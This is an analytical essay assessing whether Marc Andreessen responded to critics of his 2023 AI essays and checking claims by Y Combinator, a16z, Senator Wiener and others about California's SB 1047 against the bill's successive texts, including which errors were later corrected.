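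Masnick argued that Andreessen gets the history of caution backwards. In Masnick's account, careless early use of nuclear power led to accidents, and the backlash against them led to fewer reactors, so he sees people who work on "trust and safety" or existential risk as protecting technology from the restrictions that a disaster would bring. Andreessen could reasonably have replied that American reactors were already becoming more expensive before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He did not make this reply to Masnick anywhere prominent, if he made it at all.

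Andreessen's block of Patel is some evidence that the objection reached him, since people usually block a critic after seeing something he wrote. But Andreessen says he blocks people quickly, so he may have been reacting to an unrelated tweet. The block is not in itself a failure to respond, because Patel could still publish and Andreessen could still have answered him in an essay.

Andreessen seems never to have written a reply to Patel, Jacobs, Masnick or the partners of Point Nine by name, though he may have answered one of them in a post or briefly on one of the many podcasts he has recorded. In February 2023, before either essay, he told Patel in a friendly interview that he wrote only intermittently and liked to experiment with new formats, so he might well have preferred to reply out loud. Still, Patel's podcast, where he had already been a guest, would have been the natural place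 to do so.

### The reissues of January 2026

In January 2026, a16z republished both 2023 podcasts. It told listeners when the episodes had first aired and directed them to the two essays, but the new descriptions contain no correction and no reply to a critic. In its summary of the episode by Andreessen and Casado, the firm again describes fears of existential catastrophe as "misplaced". The summary ends by saying that AI "may help save" the world, which is more cautious than the essay's title, but this wording in a podcast description does not amount to a revision by Andreessen.

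The firm warns beneath the manifesto episode that all content "speaks only as of the date indicated" and that opinions may change without notice. Investment advisers commonly print such disclaimers. They are much less useful to readers than a newspaper's correction, because readers learn that any statement might be out of date but not which ones are.

The pages that carry the essays are another place to look besides the podcasts, since a16z controls them too. Old copies in the Internet Archive could reveal any unannounced edits.

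It would be unfair to fault Andreessen for not correcting every mistake in the manifesto by January 2026, because his critics had not pointed them all out. Masnick, for example, disputed his view of nuclear caution but not his account of where the precautionary principle came from. Andreessen's statement that AI has no goals was weak from the start, but the most striking evidence against it came six months after the reissues.

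The clearest case is the Stanford link, which Jacobs had shown did not support the claim Andreessen cited it for. Andreessen could have fixed this by deleting the link and adding a short note, but he does not appear to have acknowledged the mistake anywhere.

### What he has said since

Andreessen's recent remarks are mostly about economics and power. On a November 2025 podcast with Horowitz and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, he raised the worry that a few companies, governments or "super AIs" might come to "own and control everything", and said that experience had largely answered it. He said AI was turning out to be "hyperdemocratizing" because it already had about 600 million users and was on its way to five billion.

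Robert Wright accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the danger of concentrated power, but in *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, published in his newsletter Nonzero, he rejected Andreessen's argument that wide adoption of AI disproves it. The number of users shows how many people find AI useful, but concentration depends on how many companies supply it and whether users can easily switch. If five billion people relied on one company's model for news and advice, that company would have enormous influence, and each new user would add to it.

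Wright had pointed out a similar mismatch the year before. Andreessen had dismissed past panics about outsourcing, arguing that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. But people who worry about outsourcing fear that jobs will move from their country to another, and a worldwide total can't show whether that happened.

Wright is also open to criticism. Despite his headline, he says he does not think Andreessen is dumb and doubts that Andreessen is consciously dishonest. He then uses Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This explains an opponent's view by his income, as Andreessen did when he said safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". Wright still passes the response test because he answered the argument first.

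Andreessen has not become more cautious about jobs. In an interview with the venture capital podcast 20VC, he called the idea that AI displaces labour "100% incorrect" and said that essentially every large company is overstaffed, many of them by 75%. The two claims are compatible if companies are only cutting people they never needed and those people soon find other work. But people worried about AI and jobs are asking whether those workers will find other work, and at what pay.

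In late June 2026 a16z posted two more long conversations with Andreessen. According to the firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and policy choices. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The emphasis has moved from arguing against predictions of catastrophe to removing obstacles, much as it did between his two essays of 2023.

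Andreessen is entitled to find the economics more interesting. But both conversations came out a couple of weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and he does not appear to have said much about it since. He told Thompson in 2023 what kind of event would alarm him, and the attack was the first widely known event to come anywhere near that description. If he thinks it falls short, he could explain why in a few paragraphs.

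### Who had a claim to an answer?

Andreessen published about 12,000 words of essays in 2023 and could have answered the best objection in perhaps 500. He has more critics than most people and doesn't owe each of them a reply. He also told Stratechery that people who invest in companies and sit on their boards have to consider how their words affect those who rely on them. Most commentators don't have this constraint, and he is right that it limits what he can say, but it did not stop him publishing the essays.

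Patel had the strongest claim to a reply, because he agreed with much of the essay and attacked the step on which the rest of Andreessen's case against extinction risk depends. Point Nine also had a good claim, because its partners invest in AI startups and agreed with everything Andreessen said about AI's benefits. Andreessen could hardly have classed them as Baptists or Bootleggers. It is less certain that he saw their rejoinder.

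Masnick and the statistician Nate Silver were the critics of the manifesto who most deserved an answer. Silver agreed with 84% of its roughly 108 statements but objected to accelerating in the face of an existential risk. That much agreement makes it hard to accuse him of demoralizing society. Jacobs had a weaker claim to a reply because his annotations were rude, but he was still entitled to a correction of the link error he pointed out.

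The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, another well-known sceptic, has shown that answering critics is practical. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but he wrote Alexander an open letter setting out why AI might not be so dangerous and invited a response. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" before taking up his arguments. In November Pinker published a long article, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on intelligence, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Readers can now compare the two men's written arguments and see which points each left unanswered.

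Pinker is a professor, and arguing with people in print is part of his job. Distinguishing Andreessen from him on that basis was reasonable in 2023, when Andreessen was a private investor with a website, but it is less persuasive now. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an announcement by the Washington think tank that hosted his June conversation with Girishankar, describes Andreessen as an adviser to the President through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Patel asked what happens if companies build models more capable than people before anyone understands how to control them. In 2023 Andreessen could treat that as one podcaster's opinion, but the President might now need him to answer it.

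## What did opponents say about SB 1047, and which claims were wrong?

Andreessen's essays were mostly about how AI will behave, while the argument over SB 1047 was largely about what the bill required. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between February and September 2024. Most of the letters quoted below are about the versions of 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, and lawmakers changed several of the disputed clauses in August.

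Senator Wiener's letter of 1 July responded one by one to claims by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page document signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days before the governor's veto, concluded that opponents had misrepresented the bill on four points. Brookings attributes such commentaries to their authors alone, so this is one analyst's reading.

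### Jail for failing to anticipate misuse

In June, Y Combinator told lawmakers that because of the bill's perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Others repeated the idea, including From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, which warned that the bill would incarcerate developers who failed to predict how people would use their models.

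Perjury is lying under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, correctly gives the maximum sentence in California as four years. To convict, a jury must find that the defendant stated something as true while knowing it was false.

Under the 5 June text, a developer had to send the state an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury. It could claim an exemption from most of the duties by certifying, also under penalty of perjury, why its model lacked dangerous capabilities. If it made a "good faith error" in claiming the exemption, it still counted as compliant as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. A developer that overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks, including misuse, could lose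 the exemption and become subject to the ordinary duties, but this was not a crime.

Lawmakers removed the exemption on 20 June and kept the annual certification. The 3 July text required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign it. The certification had to describe the critical harms the model "may reasonably cause or enable", assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them, and explain how the signer had checked compliance.

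Suppose a chief technology officer signs a certification that describes a risk of cyberattacks but omits biological weapons, because her team tested for that risk and found nothing. If someone uses the model to make a pathogen a year later, she has made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but she has not lied. She would have committed perjury if her team had found the danger and she had sworn that it found none.

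In a third, harder case, she swears without qualification that the tests took place but hasn't checked. California's Penal Code treats this as equivalent to knowingly lying, although an honest belief that the statement was true is a defence. Wiener left this case out when he described perjury as an intentional lie. But he was right about the claim he was answering when he wrote that good-faith mistakes, harms caused by a model and wrong predictions about its performance are not perjury.

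He was less fair to a16z. He quoted it as saying that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", and called this misleading. It was literally true, because the bill would expand the scope of the crime of perjury, according to the official summary at its head.

a16z conceded in August that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". It then argued that officers might still face criminal liability if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", which is hard to square with the concession, or with the word "reasonably" in the clause. It also complained that no software developer had ever had to certify risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". The July text did not require that either. The first certification was due within 30 days after release, and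 the annual ones applied while the model remained available.

*California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a better version of this worry. Leading researchers disagree about what harms a model could cause, so it is unclear how an engineering team could determine them and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. a16z added that lawyers would tell the team to list every risk imaginable, which would make the certifications less informative, and cited research on overlong financial disclosures. Both are reasonable objections to a criminal penalty, even if nobody would go to jail for an honest mistake. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) also described the penalty much more accurately than Y Combinator had, warning of possible "imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities". But the letter,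 sent in August, quoted a formula for the fines that lawmakers had already replaced.

Brookings agreed with Wiener about what perjury means. It also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win, and that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. In August, lawmakers replaced the perjury clause with the civil liability that California already imposes for lying in documents submitted to the state. Y Combinator's claim was false under every version of the bill available that June.

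### Proving that a model can never cause harm

Opponents also complained that developers would have to prove, guarantee or certify that no possible use of their model could lead to catastrophe. Brookings reports that opponents at Caltech called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible". They were right about that, but the bill did not require that confidence. Chamber of Progress wrote that developers would have to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" or risk a perjury charge.

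The complaint had more basis in the spring. An April analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version of the bill under which a developer claiming the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. That is a demanding standard, even with the word "reasonably". On 5 June the California Legislature replaced the phrase with "provide reasonable assurance", which under the bill's definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

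From 20 June, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer therefore did not have to be certain, and some risk was acceptable. Suppose a laboratory hires biologists to try to extract weapons advice from its model. They get nothing they could not have found in a textbook, and the laboratory releases the model with the usual safeguards. Later somebody finds an ingenious way around them. The laboratory would have broken a law that required proof of safety, but under the June text a court would have asked whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, given what the laboratory could have known.

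Chamber of Progress based its case on a partial quotation, telling readers that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. Those words described an optional exemption, which required reasonable assurance of this, with a reasonable margin for safety. A developer that couldn't give that assurance could skip the exemption and follow the ordinary rules.

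The California Chamber of Commerce was right that the exemption was seriously flawed, because a developer could claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and its amendments removed the exemption. But the Chamber also claimed that the rule prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an overstatement, since nobody had to claim the exemption.

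Wiener's letter of 1 July did not address this claim separately. a16z's reply in effect refutes it, because a16z quoted the sentence about certainty and complained instead that, beyond ruling out certainty, the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant. That complaint was fair. American auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, but they have detailed standards for reaching it, and nobody had agreed on equivalent standards for testing AI.

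From 5 June onwards, the claim that developers had to prove a model could never cause harm was false. Brookings thought "reasonable assurance" was probably a stricter standard than "reasonable care", which replaced it in August and has hundreds of years of court decisions behind it. It also thought the misrepresentation had probably helped bring about the change.

### Startups and fine-tuning

Brookings called the claim that SB 1047 applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. Wiener and a16z both described the bill's text inaccurately. On 1 July Wiener repeatedly denied the claim, writing that "the bill doesn't apply to startups". On 2 August a16z replied that it did, and that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

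The July text of SB 1047 had the same computing thresholds as the final bill, 10^26 operations for training a model from scratch and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered one. It also had the same $100 million minimum cost for training from scratch, but lawmakers didn't add the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning until August. So a16z was right that the fine-tuning test in July did not depend on cost. Wiener was wrong when he wrote that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, although elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned fine-tuning with "massive amounts of compute".

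Operations cost money, though, so in practice a developer had to spend a certain amount to meet the fine-tuning test. A leading chip in mid-2024 could do very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost about $2 an hour to rent. At that speed, 10^24 operations take nearly 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million. Reaching 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $42 million, and reaching 10^26 about $140 million.

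Three invented companies show where the lines fell:

| Company and training run | Computing cost | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic-software startup fine-tunes a covered model with 10^23 operations | $140,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| A translation company fine-tunes a covered model with 4 × 10^25 operations | $56 million | Covered | Covered |
| The translation company does the same after computing prices fall by 90% | $5.6 million | Covered | Not covered |
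| A startup that has raised $400 million trains its own model with 5 × 10^25 operations | $70 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same startup trains its next model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations | $210 million | Covered | Covered |

The clinic startup, typical of the companies many people had in mind, would have had no duties under the July or the final text. a16z reached the opposite conclusion through the term "covered model derivative", which included any modified copy of a covered model. It wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. But the safety duties applied to a "developer", which the bill defined as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power to pass the test. The derivatives clause determined which copies the original developer had to answer for, and did not make everyone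 who modified a copy a developer. a16z's letter does not quote the definition of "developer", and Brookings rightly faulted the firm for misconstruing it.

The last row shows why Wiener's blanket denial was also wrong. Nothing in the bill exempted startups, and a young company with a large enough budget would have been covered. But a16z's evidence that such startups were already common is weak. It noted that many AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The startup in the table has raised $400 million, and its first model still falls below the threshold. The law firm Orrick (2024), which had no obvious reason to favor the bill, described its targets in July as entities training "the most powerful and well-funded" models.

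a16z made a plainer mistake when it said that at least three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The number of operations it had in mind was the number used to train those models from scratch. The threshold applied to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered, and by Wiener's account no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. On the evidence a16z gave, the number of covered models was zero, so its forecast that the number would "at least triple within the year" had nothing to multiply.

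Its underlying worry about growth has more merit. If the computing used for training grows 4.1-fold a year, a company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations for one model will pass 10^26 in about eight months. a16z compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would cover a modern smartphone. The comparison is wrong for models trained from scratch, because the bill covered only runs that also cost more than $100 million, so a run would no longer be covered if cheaper computing brought it below that price. The comparison does hold for fine-tuning under the July text, as the translation company's second run shows, but the August amendment fixed that problem.

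a16z also claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the new state agency's power to change the thresholds after 2027. The July text required any change to reflect scientific literature and accepted international standards, to concentrate on the models posing the greatest risk, and to take account of comments from academics, industry and open-source developers. The agency could not touch the $100 million minimum.

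Y Combinator had claimed more loosely in June that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed. a16z suggested something similar in its letter, that the bill's broad definition of artificial intelligence might cover "ordinary tools". The definition was broad, but the duties on developers applied only above the thresholds.

The bill could still have affected startups indirectly. a16z warned that a business built on someone else's covered model might lose access if the Attorney General had the model shut down. Replying that startups were not covered didn't address this concern. A court could order a shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the July text did not define how much harm was required.

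Wiener also made a factual error about liability. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the text in print on 1 July, only some remedies, such as deleting a model, required harm or an imminent threat. For violations in 2026 or later, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the training cost even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener's description became roughly true seven weeks after he gave it, when an August amendment restricted lawsuits to cases of actual or imminent harm. Brookings calls this the most significant change to the bill and says that Anthropic requested it.

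His claim that people injured by an AI model could already sue its developer was better supported. a16z replied that contracts usually bar negligence claims against software makers, and cited a California case about purely economic loss. But the harms covered by the bill were mostly deaths, injuries and destroyed property, and the economic-loss rule does not protect a company from lawsuits by people it has physically injured.

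### The kill switch and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after which its developer can't control the copies. In June, ITPro reported Y Combinator's argument that the bill's "killswitch" could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had recently started an AI company, made the same objection later that summer. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so a law requiring them to have that ability would make it impossible to publish a covered model's weights.

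The bill required each developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. How far that extended depends heavily on the date:

- The 5 June text covered machines controlled by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded, in very awkward language, models that people had obtained under a standard licence open to everyone. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that this was meant to reassure open-source developers.
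- The texts of 20 June and 3 July dropped that exclusion. They defined full shutdown as stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".
- The final text required the ability to stop all three, and the second item became "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Wiener wrote on 1 July that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession. a16z replied that the wording about control referred only to derivatives, so the requirement applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not".

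a16z's reading was reasonable. When a drafter puts a condition on one item in a list and leaves it off the item before, a court may well conclude that the difference was deliberate. But Wiener had a reply that he did not use. The bill counted even "an unmodified copy" of a covered model as a derivative. Everything that a member of the public downloads is a copy, so the condition about control applied to it, and "a covered model" would then mean the original on the developer's own machines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection plainly intended this, since it assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

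Brookings correctly called the wording ambiguous. The June amendment was meant to clarify the position of open models but made it less clear than it had been two weeks earlier. It also used the word "any", so a company that could stop only its own training run might have complied under a literal reading. Wiener should not have called this crystal clear. On 11 August he still insisted, in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, that "the bill is clear" on the point, and eight days later the amended text added the missing words.

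Two of a16z's other arguments about the kill switch were weaker. It said every developer would have to build one, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But a company about to spend $140 million on computing knows roughly what it is buying, and the bill let developers rely on their own reasonable assessment of the cost. a16z also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption that hackers could exploit, but the Assembly committee had explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, without changing the model.

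The heavier burden on open-weight models came from other clauses, which critics focused on the kill switch tended to miss. Under the July text, a developer had to take reasonable measures to stop derivatives from causing critical harm, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative "can cause or enable" such harm. These duties extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations.

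The Assembly committee doubted whether any developer could meet that obligation. It cited a leak, which it warned might not be reliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on what the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one for every 65 million in the training data. A stranger could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that the original developer would be responsible for. Brookings adds that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

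Y Combinator's claim that the bill was a de facto ban on open release is false for most models and defensible for the most dangerous ones. If a laboratory found that its new covered model could give expert help with making a pathogen, and trained it to refuse such requests, it could probably sell access through its own servers. But it could hardly publish the weights, because anyone could quickly remove the refusals. For that model the bill came close to a ban on open release, which is what its supporters wanted. A laboratory whose model had no such abilities could have published it after testing. Y Combinator was wrong to blame the ban mainly on the kill switch, although the wording that it and a16z complained about in June and July did need fixing.

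### Escaping by leaving California

Y Combinator wrote in June that companies outside California would "be free from this burden as written", which would create a massive incentive to move. It also warned, in a passage quoted by Geek News Central, that even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states could damage California's budget, which was already in deficit. Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's data privacy law, applied to "any developer doing business in California", wherever its headquarters were. He repeated this to Lofgren in August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024).

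Neither the July text nor the final text contained such a limit. Both defined a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model, and defined a person without mentioning California. The limit's absence is more noticeable because California's privacy law does include one: it applies to a business that "does business in the State of California". Wiener presumably expected courts to read the limit into his bill.

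a16z caught this. It wrote that the bill could apply even to developers that had no customers, business or other dealings in California, and it was right, at least about who counted as a developer. (The definition of critical infrastructure did refer to effects "in the state".) But the next sentence of its letter asserts that the bill "will not regulate the conduct of developers outside of California", so that companies could avoid it by moving away. In two consecutive sentences, a16z seems to complain that the bill would reach everybody and that it would reach only people in California.

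The two statements can be reconciled. Courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders unless the legislature makes clear that they should, and a16z mentions this presumption just before the two sentences. Because the bill did not mention location, a court might have confined it to conduct within California. A company that trained its models in Nevada would then have escaped at least some of the duties. On this reading, moving would work because the bill set no geographic limit.

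But the reconciliation weakens a16z's constitutional argument. The firm had introduced the passage by saying that the bill "runs headlong into" the principle that a state may legislate only for its own territory. If a court would have read the bill narrowly, it would not have conflicted with that principle. Lawyers often argue that a bill is unlawful if it is broad and easy to avoid if it is narrow, which is legitimate when they label these as alternatives. a16z presented both as facts about the same bill, and they cannot both be true.

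Moving would also probably not have been enough on either reading. Some of the duties applied when a developer made a model available for commercial or public use, and a Nevada company that sells a model to Californians is making it available in California. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, most of which live in other states. a16z cites the case for the rule that states may not excessively burden interstate trade, which most of the justices did keep in some form, but does not mention that California won.

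A laboratory that left the state but kept its Californian customers would probably have had to test its models before release, much as Wiener said. California's power to regulate how the laboratory trained them is less certain. The bill's text left a gap that judges would have had to fill, so Y Combinator was at best guessing when it said outside companies would be free of the burden. Wiener was also guessing when he said the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Brookings did not include this dispute in its list of four misrepresentations.

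The separate claim that companies would leave California was a prediction. As evidence against it, Wiener said that earlier warnings about the state's regulations had not come true and that San Francisco had come "roaring back" after the pandemic. a16z answered with figures from the trade association CompTIA showing that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. It also listed Apple, Tesla and "HP" as companies that had moved their headquarters or built large facilities elsewhere. The article it cites for HP is about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, and according to its headline, the move was meant to save costs and recruit talent. None of the three moves was related to AI regulation.

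Its closest parallel was Europe, where Apple and Meta had just decided to withhold some AI products because of EU rules. That is reasonable evidence that strict rules can reduce a region's access to products, but Apple and Meta did not relocate. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody knows what its effects would have been. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that he signed a different AI safety bill, SB 53, a year later, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 is lighter and focuses mainly on transparency, so its effects would not settle the argument about SB 1047.

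### Predictions, and critics with no fund to protect

Much of what opponents said was prediction, which nobody could check at the time. a16z said that compliance would cost startups more than large companies, because large companies already have lawyers, and that this would concentrate the market. Others thought the new regulator would act arbitrarily. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the AI startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Someone who had read the bill correctly could reasonably share these fears. Wiener's supporters also made predictions, for example that the bill's duties would be cheap to meet because the large laboratories had already promised to do the testing.

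Opponents also made accurate complaints about the bill's text. a16z pointed out that the July version did not protect confidential safety documents from requests under California's public records law, and lawmakers exempted those documents in August. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that the public computing centre promised to researchers had shrunk to a feasibility study, and the final text did require only a report setting out a framework for the centre.

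Some critics did not speak for investors or companies, though they had constituents who worked in the industry. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener in the summer. Her central objection, as Wiener quotes it, was that the bill was "addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited her and Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, in its letter to the governor.

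This is mostly a judgment about priorities, so quoting the bill cannot refute it. Wiener replied that existential risks were "not the focus" of the legislation, which he said dealt with more tangible dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid. He also listed nine other bills then before the legislature on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, which was a good answer to the charge of neglect. His claim about the bill's focus was only partly convincing, because the Assembly committee's analysis opened with a warning about "human extinction" and then recommended the bill as a framework for overseeing that danger. Still, the harms named in the bill started at mass casualties or $500 million of damage, well short of extinction.

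Lofgren also said that the safety standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener cited a detailed draft from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and promises companies had made at a summit in Seoul. Lofgren was largely right, because neither was a finished standard. Wiener's better argument was that lawmakers who wait until standards are complete will never pass anything. He easily answered her remark that the bill was "moving quickly", since he had published an outline eleven months earlier.

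Like a16z and Y Combinator, she also objected to the kill switch and predicted that companies would leave. Wiener told her she had described the shutdown clause inaccurately. Based on the version of the bill in print on 11 August, her reading was as defensible as his.

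## Were the disputed claims withdrawn after they were challenged?

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made claims about SB 1047 that the bill's text contradicted. Senator Wiener told them so publicly on 1 July 2024, three months before the governor's veto, so they had time to correct themselves. a16z replied at length, conceded one point and dropped another claim without saying so. Y Combinator does not appear to have replied.

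### The exchange of letters

a16z released a podcast about the bill on 6 June, *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), and posted an edited transcript on 19 June. In the transcript, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), the a16z partner Anjney Midha said that developers would have to show that their models "can’t possibly be used" in any of the dangerous ways that the bill listed. He asked listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly member and speak up online. Y Combinator published its letter on 21 June. By Fortune's account, a16z issued its own open letter a week before Wiener answered them both.

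Wiener rebutted the firms' claims and asked for detailed proposals to improve the bill, which he said neither had sent. Midha had said that startups, founders and investors felt "blindsided" by the bill. That may have been true of many founders, but Wiener wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had consulted, in 2023.

Wiener complained that neither firm had said how else to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The complaint was unfair to a16z, because Midha had described an alternative twelve days earlier. Midha wanted lawmakers to punish people who misuse models, place "zero liability" on those who build them, and spend more on AI for defence. Wiener could reasonably think this inadequate, and it was not the amendment he had asked for.

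In its 14-page reply of 2 August, a16z addressed Wiener's main points under separate headings. That meets the response test, which requires only that a speaker address the criticism, though several of the firm's arguments were weak. The firm also asked Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury clause and offered further talks, but it did not suggest replacement wording for any clause.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, reported in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that Wiener had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic proposed in a letter. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic's involvement led to the amendments under which a developer could be punished only if its model harmed the public. Anthropic still declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

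Ball thought Anthropic's letter sensible and had hoped for a compromise, though he doubted one would follow. From the New World, which also opposed the bill, called the August changes "basic and insufficient". It said lawmakers had eliminated the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, "in name only", because a Board of Frontier Models replaced it. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, had advertised the division's "elimination", and From the New World was right that this gave an incomplete picture. But the change also narrowed the regulator's role. Brookings describes the board as a streamlined body that would update the thresholds and issue technical guidance, in place of a division with broader functions.

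Wiener told Lawfare that some opponents were not engaging constructively and were taking a "get off my lawn" approach. If he meant a16z, the criticism was harsh, because the firm had sent him 14 pages of legal argument, although it still had not sent him a draft amendment.

### What the firms did about their errors

a16z's clearest error about the bill was the claim that developers must prove their models "can't possibly" be dangerous. From 5 June, the bill expressly did not require certainty. The podcast came out a day later, so Midha may have recorded it before he could read the new text. But a16z had two more weeks to edit the transcript, in which the interviewer asks about another amendment that added the $100 million floor, so someone at the firm was following the changes.

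By August a16z knew about the clause on certainty, because its letter quotes it. In the letter the firm did not repeat its earlier claim that developers had to prove a negative, but it did not say that the claim was wrong. In September 2026 the June transcript containing the claim was still on the firm's website, uncorrected. The firm's usual notice about dated content does not excuse the claim, because it was already false on 19 June.

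a16z came close to openly withdrawing its perjury claim when it conceded that Wiener was "generally correct", but few people would have learned of the concession. Pirate Wires (2024) reported the letter's criticisms of the bill without mentioning it. Under the correction test, a16z gets the middle grade for its main error, because it quietly dropped the claim, and a slightly better one on perjury.

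Y Combinator does worse. Politico's California newsletter had called its June letter an "opening salvo", but the accelerator does not appear to have published any answer to Wiener. This silence is harder to excuse than ignoring an obscure critic or a minor point. Wiener is the senator who represents Y Combinator's district, he addressed his letter to its leadership, and he disputed the June letter's most alarming claim, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

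Y Combinator may have answered him privately, but that would not have helped the founders of more than 140 startups who had signed the letter, or the people who believed it. One email to the signatories, explaining that perjury means knowingly lying, would have been enough. No later statement in which Y Combinator repeated the jail claim has come to light, so it left the error uncorrected but did not necessarily defend it.

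Wiener did not fully correct his disputed claims either. On 2 August a16z disputed, with good reason, his account of both the bill's geographic reach and its shutdown clause. Nine days later he repeated that account to Representative Zoe Lofgren without answering the firm's objections. He then fixed the shutdown clause, and amending a bill is probably the most useful correction a legislator can make. He never limited the bill to companies doing business in California, and he does not seem to have explained why he thought it already contained that limit.

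### Lovely's charge

After the August amendments, the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author argued in *Lies and deception* (2024) that a16z had built its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". They said the two most important false claims were about proving safety and about the emergency shutdown.

Lovely and his co-author quote Midha's sentence accurately and correctly say that the bill contradicted it when he made it. Their argument about the shutdown clause is weaker because it relies on Wiener's assurance that the point was "crystal clear", although the wording stayed ambiguous until August. They wrote that the shutdown claim "continues to form a crucial part" of the campaign, but they gave no example of a16z making it after the August text appeared.

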